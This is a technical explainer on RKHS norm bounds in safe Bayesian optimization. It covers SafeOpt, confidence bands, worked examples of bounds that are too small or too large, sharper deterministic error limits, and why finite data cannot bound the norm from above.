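# Estimating or avoiding RKHS norm bounds for unknown functions

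## What is an RKHS norm bound, and why does a safety certificate need one?

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a space of functions with its own measure of size, the RKHS norm, which grows as a function becomes taller or more irregular. An RKHS norm bound is a number, B, assumed to be at least the norm of an unknown function. Many machine-learning methods for safety-critical experiments depend on such a bound. Given B, a few measurements yield a guaranteed range for the function everywhere else, so an engineer can declare an action safe before trying it. Without B, the range is infinitely wide. Choosing B is difficult because it depends on the function the engineer is trying to learn.

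Controller tuning is the standard example. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, work through an example with a cart that balances a pole. They fix three of the controller's four gains, vary the fourth from −10 to −2, and score each value by a 30-second run in which the cart has to follow jumps in its reference position. If a gain is unstable, someone may have to stop the run before the hardware is damaged. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a quadrotor by experiment, where a bad setting can cause a crash.

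Each setting x has a safety score f(x), and the setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The function f is fixed but unknown, and each experiment reveals one value of it, usually with some noise. Safe Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting, but may try a setting only if it already counts as safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this form of the problem and called it "clearly a hopeless task" without assumptions about f. If f can do anything between two measured settings, even repeated good results at both give no information about the settings between them.

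### Kernels, their function spaces and the norm

The assumption that makes progress possible concerns how strongly the score at one setting constrains the score at another. A kernel k expresses this: k(x, z) is a number that says how tightly the values of f at x and z hang together. The running example from here on is the kernel

k(x, z) = exp(−|x − z|/ℓ)

on an interval [a, b]. The length scale ℓ controls how fast the tie weakens; at a distance of ℓ it has dropped from 1 to about 0.37.

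A function k of two arguments is a kernel only if it is symmetric and the sum Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is nonnegative for any settings x₁, …, xₙ and any weights α₁, …, αₙ. The sum must be nonnegative because we will use it as a squared length.

Pin one argument of the kernel and it becomes an ordinary function, k(·, x₁), which in the running example is a pointed bump centred on x₁. Add up finitely many bumps with weights to get g = Σᵢ αᵢk(·, xᵢ), and let the squared size of g be

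‖g‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The RKHS of k contains all such sums, together with the limits of those sequences of sums that converge in this norm. Each kernel generates exactly one such space. The inner product that belongs to the norm has a property that does most of the work below, the reproducing property:

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩.

The value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel function k(·, x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x). A bound on the norm therefore limits how high or low f can go at each x, even before any measurements.

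A general f in the space is not a finite sum of bumps. As Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, point out, the double sum above then gives no way to calculate its norm. For the running example there is another route. *Extensions of Positive Definite Functions* (2015) treats the case ℓ = 1, where the norm includes a boundary term that sits at the two ends of the interval. For any ℓ the formula is

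‖f‖² = ½(f(a)² + f(b)²) + ½∫(ℓ f′(x)² + f(x)²/ℓ) dx.

One can check it against the reproducing property. The bump k(·, z) has slope k/ℓ to the left of z and −k/ℓ to the right. In the inner product of f with the bump, the integrand is therefore half the derivative of f·k on the left and minus half of it on the right. The two integrals add up to f(z) minus half of f·k at each end of the interval. The boundary term adds those two halves back, which leaves f(z).

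In this formula, the f² term makes the norm grow with the height of f, and the f′² term makes it grow with steepness. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes the norm similarly for kernels in general, as large when f is large or not smooth. For f(x) = x on [−1, 1] with ℓ = 1, the boundary term contributes 1 and the integral 4/3, so ‖f‖² = 7/3 and ‖f‖ = 1.5275. On the same interval, sin(πx) also has a maximum height of 1, but its norm is 2.33. With five times as many oscillations, sin(5πx) has a norm of 11.1.

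The norm depends on the kernel and its length scale as well as on f, so a norm bound is meaningful only once both are fixed. For f(x) = x on the same interval, the formula gives ‖f‖² = 1 + ℓ + 1/(3ℓ), so the norm is 2.11 at ℓ = 0.1 and 3.32 at ℓ = 10. Changing the type of kernel can matter more. Under the running example's kernel, |x| has the same norm as x despite its kink. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−|x − z|²/γ²), is probably the most familiar one in machine learning. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* notes that its RKHS contains only infinitely differentiable functions, so |x| lies outside the space and has no finite bound B.

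### Exact measurements

Suppose first that the measurements carry no noise. Infinitely many functions in the RKHS pass through the data points, and one of them has the smallest norm. This is the interpolant, s. Let y be the list of measured values, K the matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and κ(x) the list of kernel values k(x₁, x), …, k(xₙ, x) that tie a new setting x to the old ones. Then

s(x) = κ(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, with ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

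Both are a matter of routine linear algebra.

How far can f stray from s? Part of the answer depends only on where the measurements lie. The power function,

P(x) = √(k(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀK⁻¹κ(x)),

is zero at every measured setting and grows with distance from them. It does not involve the measured values. Geometrically, P(x) is the length of whatever remains of the bump at x after one has subtracted the best possible combination of the bumps at the data points.

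The other part of the answer is the norm. Since f and s agree at every data point, the difference f − s has inner product zero with every bump k(·, xᵢ). The interpolant is a combination of precisely those bumps, so f − s and s stand at right angles, and Pythagoras gives

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

Now apply the reproducing property to the difference: f(x) − s(x) = ⟨f − s, k(·, x)⟩. Only the leftover piece of the bump at x, with length P(x), can contribute to this inner product. Cauchy–Schwarz and the identity then yield

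|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²) ≤ P(x)·√(B² − ‖s‖²).

Everything on the right can be computed except B.

Among all functions that pass through the data and take the value v at an unmeasured x, the one with the smallest norm has squared norm ‖s‖² + (v − s(x))²/P(x)². The value v is possible if and only if this number is at most B². A sudden drop between two data points requires a larger norm the closer those points are. Without B, every v is possible at every unmeasured setting, however many measurements there are, so a certificate needs B or a substitute for it. Since every value in the inequality's range is attained by some function that fits the data and satisfies the norm bound, nobody can narrow that range without further assumptions. Wenzel and colleagues likewise describe these bounds as sharp in general.

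For example, let the safety score be f(x) = x on [−1, 1] with ℓ = 1, and suppose the machine breaks when the score falls below h = −0.5, so settings from −0.5 upwards are safe. The experimenter knows the kernel, h and a correct bound B = 1.5275, but not f. One exact measurement at x = 0.5 returns 0.5. The lower limit s(x) − P(x)·√(B² − ‖s‖²) then stays above −0.5 for settings between 0.259 and 0.741, so any of those is guaranteed to be safe to try. A second measurement, at 0.259, extends the left end of this range only to 0.110.

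Choosing a very large B when its proper value is uncertain can stop the search. With B = 3, about twice the true norm, the first measurement certifies only the settings within 0.057 on either side, instead of 0.241. If the machine's dial moves in steps of 0.1, no new setting is permitted and the search cannot proceed. Too small a B is dangerous because it can certify unsafe settings. With B = 0.7, the same calculation certifies the entire interval, including the settings near −1 that break the machine.

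### Noisy measurements

Real experiments return f(x) plus noise, and a function that passes exactly through noisy data would chase the noise. The usual tool here is Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, with the kernel as covariance. Conditioning it on the data gives a mean μ, which serves as the estimate of f, and a standard deviation σ, which says how loosely the data pin f down at each setting:

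μ(x) = κ(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹κ(x).

Here λ is the noise variance the user supplies and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0, the mean becomes the interpolant and the standard deviation becomes the power function. A positive λ adds smoothing.

Safety requires a confidence band, a lower and an upper curve that contain f between them at all settings and in all rounds of the experiment at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The band usually has the form μ(x) ± β·σ(x). The textbook interval of two standard deviations around the mean is not enough, because it covers one setting at a time and treats f itself as random.

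The error of the mean has two sources. Even if the noise happened to be zero in every experiment, the smoothing would pull μ away from f, by at most σ(x)·‖f‖. The noise adds a second error, whose size depends on luck. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take from a doctoral thesis published in 2012 a bound on the sum of the two. Put B in place of the unknown ‖f‖ and it reads

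β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R limits the noise: its tails may be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. (The equation as first displayed in the paper lacks a square root on the determinant, which would make the band wider than necessary but not invalid; the form above appears a few lines later.)

In this formula, B is an additive term. More data shrink σ but not B, and unlike in the exact case, the formula does not subtract ‖s‖² for the variation in f that the data already account for. For the single measurement at 0.5, now with R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the noise term is 3.26 and β is 4.78, so B makes up about a third of β. The neighbouring setting 0.4, which the exact calculation permitted, is now outside the permitted range even though B is correct.

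Other formulas for β exist, and they differ in the noise term. All of them contain the norm.

### How SafeOpt turns the band into permission

Sui and colleagues proposed SafeOpt, and most later methods in safe Bayesian optimization are variations on it. The user supplies a finite list of settings, a kernel, the threshold h, a seed set of settings already known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest rate at which f can change per unit of distance.

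1. Compute μ and σ from the data so far, and β from its formula. This is where B enters.
2. At every setting, form the interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x) and intersect it with the interval left over from earlier rounds. Call the two ends low(x) and up(x).
3. Enlarge the permitted set. A setting z joins it if some setting x already in the set satisfies low(x) − L·|x − z| ≥ h. In words: even if f is as low at x as the band allows, and falls as steeply as L allows on the way to z, it still clears the threshold there.
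4. Within the permitted set, pick out two kinds of candidate. One kind could still be the best setting, because up(x) is at least as high as the best guaranteed value so far. The other could open new ground, because a result as good as up(x) would bring in a setting that is not yet permitted.
5. Try the candidate with the widest interval, record the score, and return to step 1.

Sui and colleagues also describe a variant of step 3 that permits z directly when low(z) ≥ h, either alone or alongside the Lipschitz rule. The numerical example above used this direct rule. Fiedler and colleagues trace a version without any Lipschitz constant to the quadrotor work and report that it became popular, particularly in robotics. In that version, safety depends entirely on the band, and therefore on B.

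The original theorem covers the version with L. Suppose that f has the stated Lipschitz constant, that the noise is bounded, that the seed settings really are safe, and that B is valid. Then with probability at least 1 − δ every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it identifies a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one that safe steps can reach. (In Sui and colleagues the letter B bounds the squared norm and the band uses √β, so their numbers do not carry over directly.)

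If B is too small, β is too small in step 1, and low(x) may lie above f(x) in step 2. Step 3 can then admit settings it should exclude, and step 5 may try one of them. No step checks whether B is large enough. The intersection in step 2 makes the problem slightly worse, because an interval that has excluded the true value can never widen to include it again. A correct L does not correct the error, because the rule in step 3 starts from low(x).

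An engineer can usually justify the seed set, which may be the setting the machine has been running on for years. L is harder to justify than the seed set but easier than B, because it has a physical meaning as a limit on how fast the score responds to the dial. Some methods base safety on L alone. For most kernels, B has no such physical meaning. It combines the function's height and steepness, and for smoother kernels its higher derivatives as well, in proportions that depend on the length scale. Fiedler and colleagues single out the known norm bound as the most delicate of SafeOpt's assumptions for this kind of reason.

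Sui and colleagues note in a footnote to the SafeOpt paper that every function on a finite list of settings has a bounded norm if the kernel is sufficiently rich ("universal"). This guarantees that some bound B exists, but computing the band requires a numerical value for B.

### Two kinds of guarantee

This band has a frequentist guarantee. For every fixed f with ‖f‖ ≤ B, with probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise alone, the band always contains f. The guarantee therefore applies to the single f of a particular machine, provided its norm is at most B.

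A marginal guarantee requires an assumed distribution for f, such as a Gaussian process with a given kernel, instead of a norm bound. The band then holds with probability 1 − δ, averaged over both the random draw of f and the noise. This guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the band can fail almost always for some draws of f. If a thousand machines have score functions drawn from the assumed distribution and δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows a band that almost always holds on 950 of them and almost always fails on the other 50. An owner cannot tell which group a particular machine belongs to. The frequentist guarantee rules this out for every machine within the norm bound, but does not cover machines outside it.

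The better choice depends on which assumption one can justify. A manufacturer with records from many similar units may find a distribution easier to justify than a norm bound. For learning-based control, Wenzel and colleagues often consider it more appropriate to model the function as fixed but unknown. A certificate then needs either the norm bound B or some other limit on f, such as a Lipschitz constant.

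The literature has not always distinguished the two. Sui and colleagues model f as a sample from a Gaussian process and draw the 100 test functions of their synthetic experiment from one, but their theorem is about a fixed f with a bounded norm. The two readings are probably easy to confuse because they give identical formulas for μ and σ, though they differ in the multiplier β.

### Still an assumption in 2026

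More than ten years after SafeOpt, researchers who want a guarantee of this kind still tend to assume that B is known. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) study robots that learn a control policy while respecting safety limits throughout. The unknown function is the robot's dynamics. They start from a prior model, such as a simulator, and assume a known bound B on the RKHS norm of each component of the gap between that model and reality. Their β is again B plus a noise term, and they describe their assumptions as standard in the field. Working with the gap makes the assumption easier to accept, because a good simulator leaves a smaller function to bound. But someone still has to bound the simulator's error in the RKHS norm, which no instrument measures.

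In *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026) build a controller from exact measurements, using the interpolant and its error bound. They assume a known constant Γ, which plays the role of B, but acknowledge that obtaining a reliable bound that isn't overly conservative "remains an open problem". The practical workarounds they mention are estimating Γ from data with a safe Bayesian optimization algorithm and multiplying the interpolant's norm by a safety factor greater than 1.

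We can test the second suggestion on the straight line. After one exact measurement at 0.5, the interpolant has norm 0.5, but the function it approximates has norm 1.5275, so a safety factor of two or even three would have been too small.

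## What happens when the bound is wrong, and do sharper formulas help?

A norm bound B that is too small can let SafeOpt try an unsafe setting, and one that is far too large can stop the search. Researchers have measured both errors on functions they built themselves, so that they knew the true norm.

### Bounds that are too small

Fiedler and colleagues built a random function on [−2, 2] with an RKHS norm of exactly 10, using a squared-exponential kernel with a short length scale (0.2/√2). They set the safety threshold only 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average value, so a large part of the interval was probably unsafe. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant, 10% above the function's steepest slope. For each of three choices of the multiplier β, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe settings, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1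 on every measurement.

With β computed from the true norm and δ = 0.01, no run tried an unsafe setting. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs tried one, although δ = 0.01 allows for only about 100. When β was fixed at 2, 2,862 runs did so.

The fixed value follows common practice. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that set β to 2, 3 or 4 because the older formulas gave bands too wide to use. Such a constant has no guarantee, and an engineer can't tune it by trial and error when a single error may destroy the machine. The runs with B = 2.5 also cast doubt on the larger constants. If the regression used the actual noise variance, the noise term in β was at least 3.03, so β was above 5.5, and 13% of the runs still failed.

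All of these runs use one function, so the percentages show how results vary with the noise and the starting point, but not how often an engineer would encounter such a function. A companion test used 100 random functions of norm 10, with 10,000 data sets for each, and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the band failed to do so for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 4,450, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others.

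The experiment's design may explain the split. Fiedler and colleagues report that they drew the inputs in each data set from [0, 1] but checked the band over all of [−2, 2]. Far from the data, the band is 0 ± 2. A function of norm 10 can rise well above 2 there, in which case the band fails regardless of the measurements in [0, 1]. Unlike a frequentist guarantee, a marginal guarantee permits failures to be concentrated on particular functions.

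### Bounds that are too large

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) show the opposite error in an appendix to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, which is mainly about estimating the norm during the search. In their toy example, a bound five times the true norm certifies no setting, so the search can't begin.

Their version of SafeOpt is especially sensitive to a large B because a larger B both widens the band and increases the drop that the algorithm has to allow for between neighbouring settings. The algorithm calculates this drop without a separate Lipschitz constant, using the fact that f can change by at most B·d(x, z) between x and z, where d(x, z)² = k(x, x) + k(z, z) − 2k(x, z).

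The running example puts numbers on the cost. With f(x) = x on [−1, 1] and ℓ = 1 as before, suppose the experimenter measures f without noise at −1, 0 and 1. At the unmeasured setting 0.5, the interpolant is s = 0.443 and the power function is P = 0.680. The squared norm of the interpolant is 2.3130, and that of f is 2.3333, so three measurements already account for 99% of the squared norm. The half-width of the band at 0.5 is P·√(B² − ‖s‖²):

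- about 0.097 with the true norm, B = 1.5275
- 1.76 with B = 3
- 6.72 with B = 10

With the safety threshold at −0.5, the true norm gives a lower limit of 0.35 at the setting 0.5, so the experimenter may try it. With B = 3, the lower limit is −1.31 and the experimenter may not try it, even though the settings on either side scored 0 and 1. The setting is ruled out once B exceeds about 2.06, only 35% above the true norm.

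More data can make up for a loose bound, but under this kernel it takes a lot more. Midway between two measurements a distance g apart, P² equals tanh(g/2), which is close to g/2 when g is small. To bring the half-width back to 0.097 at such midpoints, the experimenter would need about 700 evenly spaced exact measurements with B = 3, and more than 10,000 with B = 10. For smoother kernels P shrinks much faster, so a loose bound matters less once the data are dense, but a safe search starts with very few measurements.

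Fiedler and colleagues point out that users have little basis for judging what value of the norm would be "very conservative".

### Closed-form limits for bounded noise

Some of a band's width comes from the formula rather than B, because the usual β does not account for the part of the norm that the data already explain. A sharper formula might therefore permit more settings with the same B.

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, avoid probability by assuming that every measurement is off by at most a known amount, ε. Their error bounds hold with certainty if ε and B are valid. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, stress that under this assumption the errors may depend on one another or share a constant bias. The approach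 therefore suits machines whose sensors drift, but users have to supply ε as well as B.

Scharnhorst and colleagues give a closed-form limit that follows this earlier work. Let s now be the interpolant through the noisy values, and let ŝ be any smoother estimate built from the bumps at the data points. Then

|f(x) − ŝ(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(B² − m²) + ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ(x)| + |s(x) − ŝ(x)|.

The weights w(x) = K⁻¹κ(x) are those with which the interpolant combines the measurements. The number m is the smallest norm a function can have while passing within ε of every measurement. (The paper writes −m² as the minimum of an auxiliary convex problem, which comes to the same thing.)

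The proof starts from the interpolant through the true, noise-free values. Nobody can compute this interpolant, but it passes within ε of every measurement, so its norm is at least m. By the exact-data inequality, f is therefore within P(x)·√(B² − m²) of it. Replacing the true values with the noisy ones moves the interpolant by at most ε·Σ|wᵢ(x)|. The last term, |s(x) − ŝ(x)|, is the distance between the noisy interpolant and the smoother estimate at the centre of the band.

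Calculating m takes some work. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) note in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* that Maddalena and colleagues let the user skip the correction that uses m. The square root then becomes B, and the formula again does not account for what the data explain.

Even with m included, the inequality has some slack. The noise values that make m smallest are generally not the ones that move the interpolant furthest at x, but the formula uses the worst case for both at once.

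### The sharpest possible limits

Scharnhorst and colleagues remove this slack by setting the upper limit at x to the largest value taken there by any function that has norm at most B and passes within ε of every measurement. The lower limit is the smallest such value.

The RKHS usually has infinitely many dimensions, so a computer can't search it directly. But any candidate f can be written as g + r, where g is a combination of the bumps at x and at the n measured settings, and r is orthogonal to all of those bumps. By the reproducing property, r is zero at x and at every measured setting. Dropping r therefore changes neither f(x) nor the fit to the data, and by Pythagoras it can't raise the norm. So for every candidate there is an equally good one made of n + 1 bumps.

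Such a function is fixed by its heights: c₁, …, cₙ at the measured settings and v at x. Finding the upper limit becomes a finite problem:

maximize v, subject to |cᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and (c, v)ᵀK₊⁻¹(c, v) ≤ B².

K₊ is the kernel matrix of the n + 1 settings, and the left side of the last condition is the squared norm of the smallest function through the chosen heights. The problem is convex, so standard solvers find its true maximum. (If x is itself a measured setting, v is one of the cᵢ and K takes the place of K₊.)

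Conversely, every permitted list of heights belongs to a function in the RKHS that satisfies all the assumptions. Some such function reaches the limit, so any narrower band would exclude a function that might be the true one.

More intuitively, the exact-data formula gives an interval at x for each list of true values c that the noise bound allows, and the program returns the outermost ends of all those intervals. Because of the constraints, new measurements can never widen the band, and its total width at a measured setting is at most 2ε, whatever B is.

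Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, solve the same problem under a weaker assumption about the noise. They limit its energy, the sum of the squared errors, to a known W². One measurement may then be far off if the others are accurate. For any λ > 0 they prove

f(x) ≤ μ(x) + σ(x)·√(B² + W²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y),

where μ and σ are the Gaussian process mean and standard deviation for that λ.

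The idea is to merge two conditions into one. A function that satisfies ‖f‖² ≤ B², with errors eᵢ that satisfy Σeᵢ² ≤ W², also satisfies

‖f‖² + Σeᵢ²/λ ≤ B² + W²/λ.

The largest f(x) under the merged condition has the closed form above. This value may be too high, because the merged condition allows a function's norm to exceed B if the errors stay below W. Lahr and colleagues show that the right λ removes this excess, so the smallest limit over all λ is the exact one. Here λ sets the relative weight of the two conditions and is no longer the noise variance. Its best value can differ across settings and between the upper and lower limits.

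The user therefore searches over a single number instead of solving a program that grows with the data. Every λ gives a valid limit, so the search can stop early. By contrast, the program of Scharnhorst and colleagues, as written above, gives valid limits only when solved to optimality, as Lahr and colleagues note. But Scharnhorst and colleagues also derive a dual form in which every feasible point gives a valid, if wider, limit.

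### How much the sharper limits gain

In the running example, suppose the three measurements are still −1, 0 and 1 but may each be off by up to 0.1. The table gives half the distance between the upper and lower limits at the input 0.5. The energy column uses W² = 0.03, the largest energy that three such errors can have. The last column uses the probabilistic band from the previous section, with R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

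| B | Exact data | Errors up to 0.1, sharpest limits | Energy up to 0.03, sharpest limits | Errors up to 0.1, closed form | Probabilistic band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5275 (true norm) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.88 | 1.90 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 6.72 | 6.81 | 6.83 | 6.82 | 9.85 |

With the true norm, the sharpest limits are about eight times narrower than the probabilistic band. They also change the decision, because their lower limit at 0.5 is −0.10, above the threshold of −0.5, whereas the probabilistic band extends far below the threshold. With B = 3, the setting is rejected under every method in the table. With B = 10, even perfect measurements would barely narrow the limits, because almost all of the width comes from B.

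Scharnhorst and colleagues found a much milder effect with denser data and a smoother kernel. They took 100 measurements of a function of two variables, with errors of up to 1, and used a squared-exponential kernel. When they raised B from 1,200 to 2,400 on an evenly spaced grid, the average width of the sharpest band grew from 6.2 to 8.5, and that of the closed form grew from 11.1 to 12.4. A probabilistic band of the usual kind doubled, from about 605 to 1,205, because its half-width is almost exactly B times σ(x). The starting value of 1,200 was itself estimated from data, so the comparison shows how sensitive each band is to B, but not whether any of them was valid.

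The sharper limits made a practical difference in one example from the same paper. Scharnhorst and colleagues wanted to check in advance whether a sequence of inputs would keep a simulated chemical reactor within its concentration constraints. At each time step, the two limits for each concentration form a box that should contain the reactor's state. The average area of the boxes was 0.178 with the closed form and 0.074 with the sharpest limits. For one sequence, a closed-form box crossed a constraint, so only the sharpest limits could certify that sequence. Here too the norms were estimated from samples, and the researchers enlarged the estimates to allow for complexity the samples might have missed.

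Probabilistic bands have an advantage when data are plentiful. Lahr and colleagues compared them with their own limits, which allow for a constant bias in the noise, on random functions of norm 1 with up to 1,000 measurements. Their limits were much narrower at first but stopped improving after a certain point, while the probabilistic band kept shrinking and eventually became narrower. The probabilistic band relies on independent errors with mean zero, which cancel out over many measurements. A constant bias would not cancel out, so if the noise is biased, the shrinking band is misleading.

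### Results from 2026

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, keep the probabilistic setting but handle the two sources of error separately. Their half-width is

B·√(σ(x)² − λ‖h(x)‖²) + a noise term,

where h(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹κ(x) lists the weights that the mean μ(x) places on the measurements. For noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the noise term is roughly the noise level times the length of h(x), times a factor that grows slowly with the number of measurements. Far from the data these weights are close to zero, so the noise term nearly vanishes. The usual formula multiplies its noise term by σ(x), which is largest in exactly those places.

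The approach also covers correlated noise and noise with heavier tails. If the user knows only the variance of the noise, the factor can become very large, and Teutsch and colleagues suggest weaker alternatives for that case. Part of the width is still proportional to B, and they list a wrong B among the limitations of their method.

In one of their own experiments, the norm bound B is too small with the values as printed, even though they had the formula for f. The experiment compares three bands by how often a controller can find an input that provably respects a safety limit. The unknown part of the system is f(x) = exp(−x²)·sin(10x), the kernel is exp(−(x − z)²/γ²) with γ = √2/20, and B is 1. The value of f is about 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157. These two points are more than four length scales apart, so the kernel between them is close to zero, and any function through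 both values has a squared norm of at least 1.90. The norm of f is therefore at least 1.38, and a Fourier calculation puts it at about 2.4. This means that none of the three bands has its guarantee in this test. A valid B would widen all three, so their order may well stay the same.

Their theorem also treats the inputs as fixed in advance. In safe Bayesian optimization, each new setting depends on earlier noisy results, and this dependence can make the errors harder to control. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) show how much harder. They study bands of the form μ(x) ± β·σ(x) and ask for the smallest β that works for every f with norm at most B and every rule for choosing inputs. For a kernel they constructed for the purpose, the answer after n measurements is, up to constant factors,

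B + (R/√λ)·√(γₙ + ln(1/δ)).

Here γₙ, the maximal information gain, is the largest value of ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of n inputs. For their kernel it grows as a power of n. Researchers had hoped to replace √γₙ with something that grows only logarithmically, as is possible when the inputs are fixed in advance. Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that no formula can do this for every kernel. The question remains open for the commonly used squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. The result also doesn't rule out better bands of a different form.

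The result also shows that, in this worst case, B appears in the lower limit on β as well as the upper one, so a better proof can reduce B's contribution by at most a constant factor.

Sharper formulas also make an accurate B more important. The sharpest limits contain exactly the values consistent with the assumptions, so they have no spare width to allow for an error in B. In the running example with exact measurements, B = 1.522 is less than 0.4% below the true norm, yet the upper limit at 0.5 is 0.483 and the band excludes the true value, 0.5.

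## Can finite data bound the norm from above?

Even the sharpest limits contain B, so an engineer would like to calculate B from the measurements. Any exact data set gives a lower bound on ‖f‖, because the minimum-norm interpolant s satisfies ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖². But a certificate needs an upper bound, and no finite data set provides one without a further assumption.

### Why the answer is no

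Take any exact data set and any unmeasured setting z, and let

g = k(·, z) − Σᵢ wᵢk(·, xᵢ), with w = K⁻¹κ(z).

This is the leftover piece of the bump at z, whose norm is P(z). It is zero at every measured setting and at right angles to the interpolant. So for any number c, the function s + c·g fits the data as well as s does, and

‖s + c·g‖² = ‖s‖² + c²P(z)².

For any proposed bound B, a large enough c makes the norm exceed B. Starting from f instead of s adds the term 2c(f(z) − s(z)) to the squared norm, but the squared norm still grows without limit as c increases.

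The argument applies only if some unmeasured setting z has P(z) > 0. For a few very simple kernels, no such setting exists once there are enough data. The kernel 1 + xz generates only straight lines, so two exact measurements determine f and its norm. For the running example and the squared-exponential kernel, P is positive at every unmeasured setting.

A narrow spike shows the problem more clearly than g does. Suppose again that f(x) = x on [−1, 1], that ℓ = 1, and that the experimenter has measured f at −1, 0 and 1. Adding a triangular spike of height 1 and half-width 0.01, centred at 0.5, leaves all three measurements unchanged. The spike's sides have slopes of ±100 over a total width of 0.02, so the steepness term ½∫f′² grows by 100, while the other terms change by less than 0.01. The squared norm rises from 2.33 to 102.34, and the norm from 1.53 to about 10.1. If the spike points downwards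 and is slightly taller than 1, the score at 0.5 falls below the threshold of −0.5, and a machine with this score function would break there.

More measurements only force the spike to be narrower. A spike of height 1 and half-width w adds about 1/w to the squared norm, so among spikes of a given height, those narrow enough to fit between closely spaced measurements increase the norm most. Even a spike of height 0.001 also raises the norm to about 10 if its half-width is 10⁻⁸, although it changes the safety score by at most 0.001. An upper bound on this norm therefore also limits details too small to matter for safety.

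Choosing each setting based on earlier results does not help. A deterministic method that does this gets the same results with and without the hidden spike, so it picks the same settings and reports the same bound. Random settings do not help either. Suppose a method draws 1,000 settings uniformly from [−1, 1] and, for f(x) = x, reports an upper bound below 300 at least 99% of the time. All 1,000 draws miss a spike of half-width 0.00001 with a probability of about 99%, and the function with this spike has a norm of about 316. For that function, the method's bound is wrong at least 98% of the time. If the method usually reports bounds above 300, a narrower spike makes it fail in the same way. Even a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability therefore needs an assumption about f.

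Scharnhorst and colleagues also stress that data alone cannot limit f at an unmeasured setting, and they add that the same holds for Lipschitz functions. Assuming that f has a finite Lipschitz constant L is not useful without a bound on L. In the example, the three measurements show that L is at least 1, which happens to be its true value, but adding the spike raises L to 101.

Ordinary numerical software has the same weakness. In *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms*, Clancy, Ding and colleagues (2013) built a spiky function whose integral is about 0.37 and integrated it with MATLAB's quad routine, using an error tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴. Quad returned 0 because the function was zero at every point it sampled. They accept that every such algorithm fails on some functions, but object that no theory tells the user which functions those are for quad.

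### Refuting a bound

Data can show that a bound is too small. The interpolant through the three measurements has norm 1.521, so B = 1.5 is too small. But B = 1.522 passes this test even though it is slightly too small.

For someone exploring safely, the more serious problem is that a measurement can refute the bound B only when the certificate has already failed for that measurement. Maddalena and colleagues point out that a new measurement raises the interpolant's norm only if it differs from what the interpolant predicted. By the formula for exact measurements, the norm exceeds B exactly when the new value falls outside the band computed from B.

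In the earlier example with a single exact measurement at 0.5, assuming B = 0.7 wrongly certified the whole interval as safe. The measurement did not contradict this bound because the interpolant's norm was only 0.5. SafeOpt would next try −1, where the band is widest, and the machine would break. The interpolant's norm would rise to 1.245 only after that measurement, showing that B = 0.7 was too small.

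When measurements are plentiful and harmless, the lower bound can be close to the truth. In an appendix, Scharnhorst and colleagues combined 25 squared-exponential bumps into a function of known norm and sampled it at 80 random points. The interpolant's norm never fell as they added points, and after about 40 it was nearly equal to the true norm. Sampling only the peaks and valleys was enough to recover more than 90% of the norm. Like Jang and colleagues, they suggest a safety factor, but warn that this offers "no hard guarantees". They could tell that 40 points were enough because they had built the function and knew its norm. On a real machine, the experimenter can't tell whether the lower bound has stopped rising because it has reached the true norm or because the samples have missed a spike.

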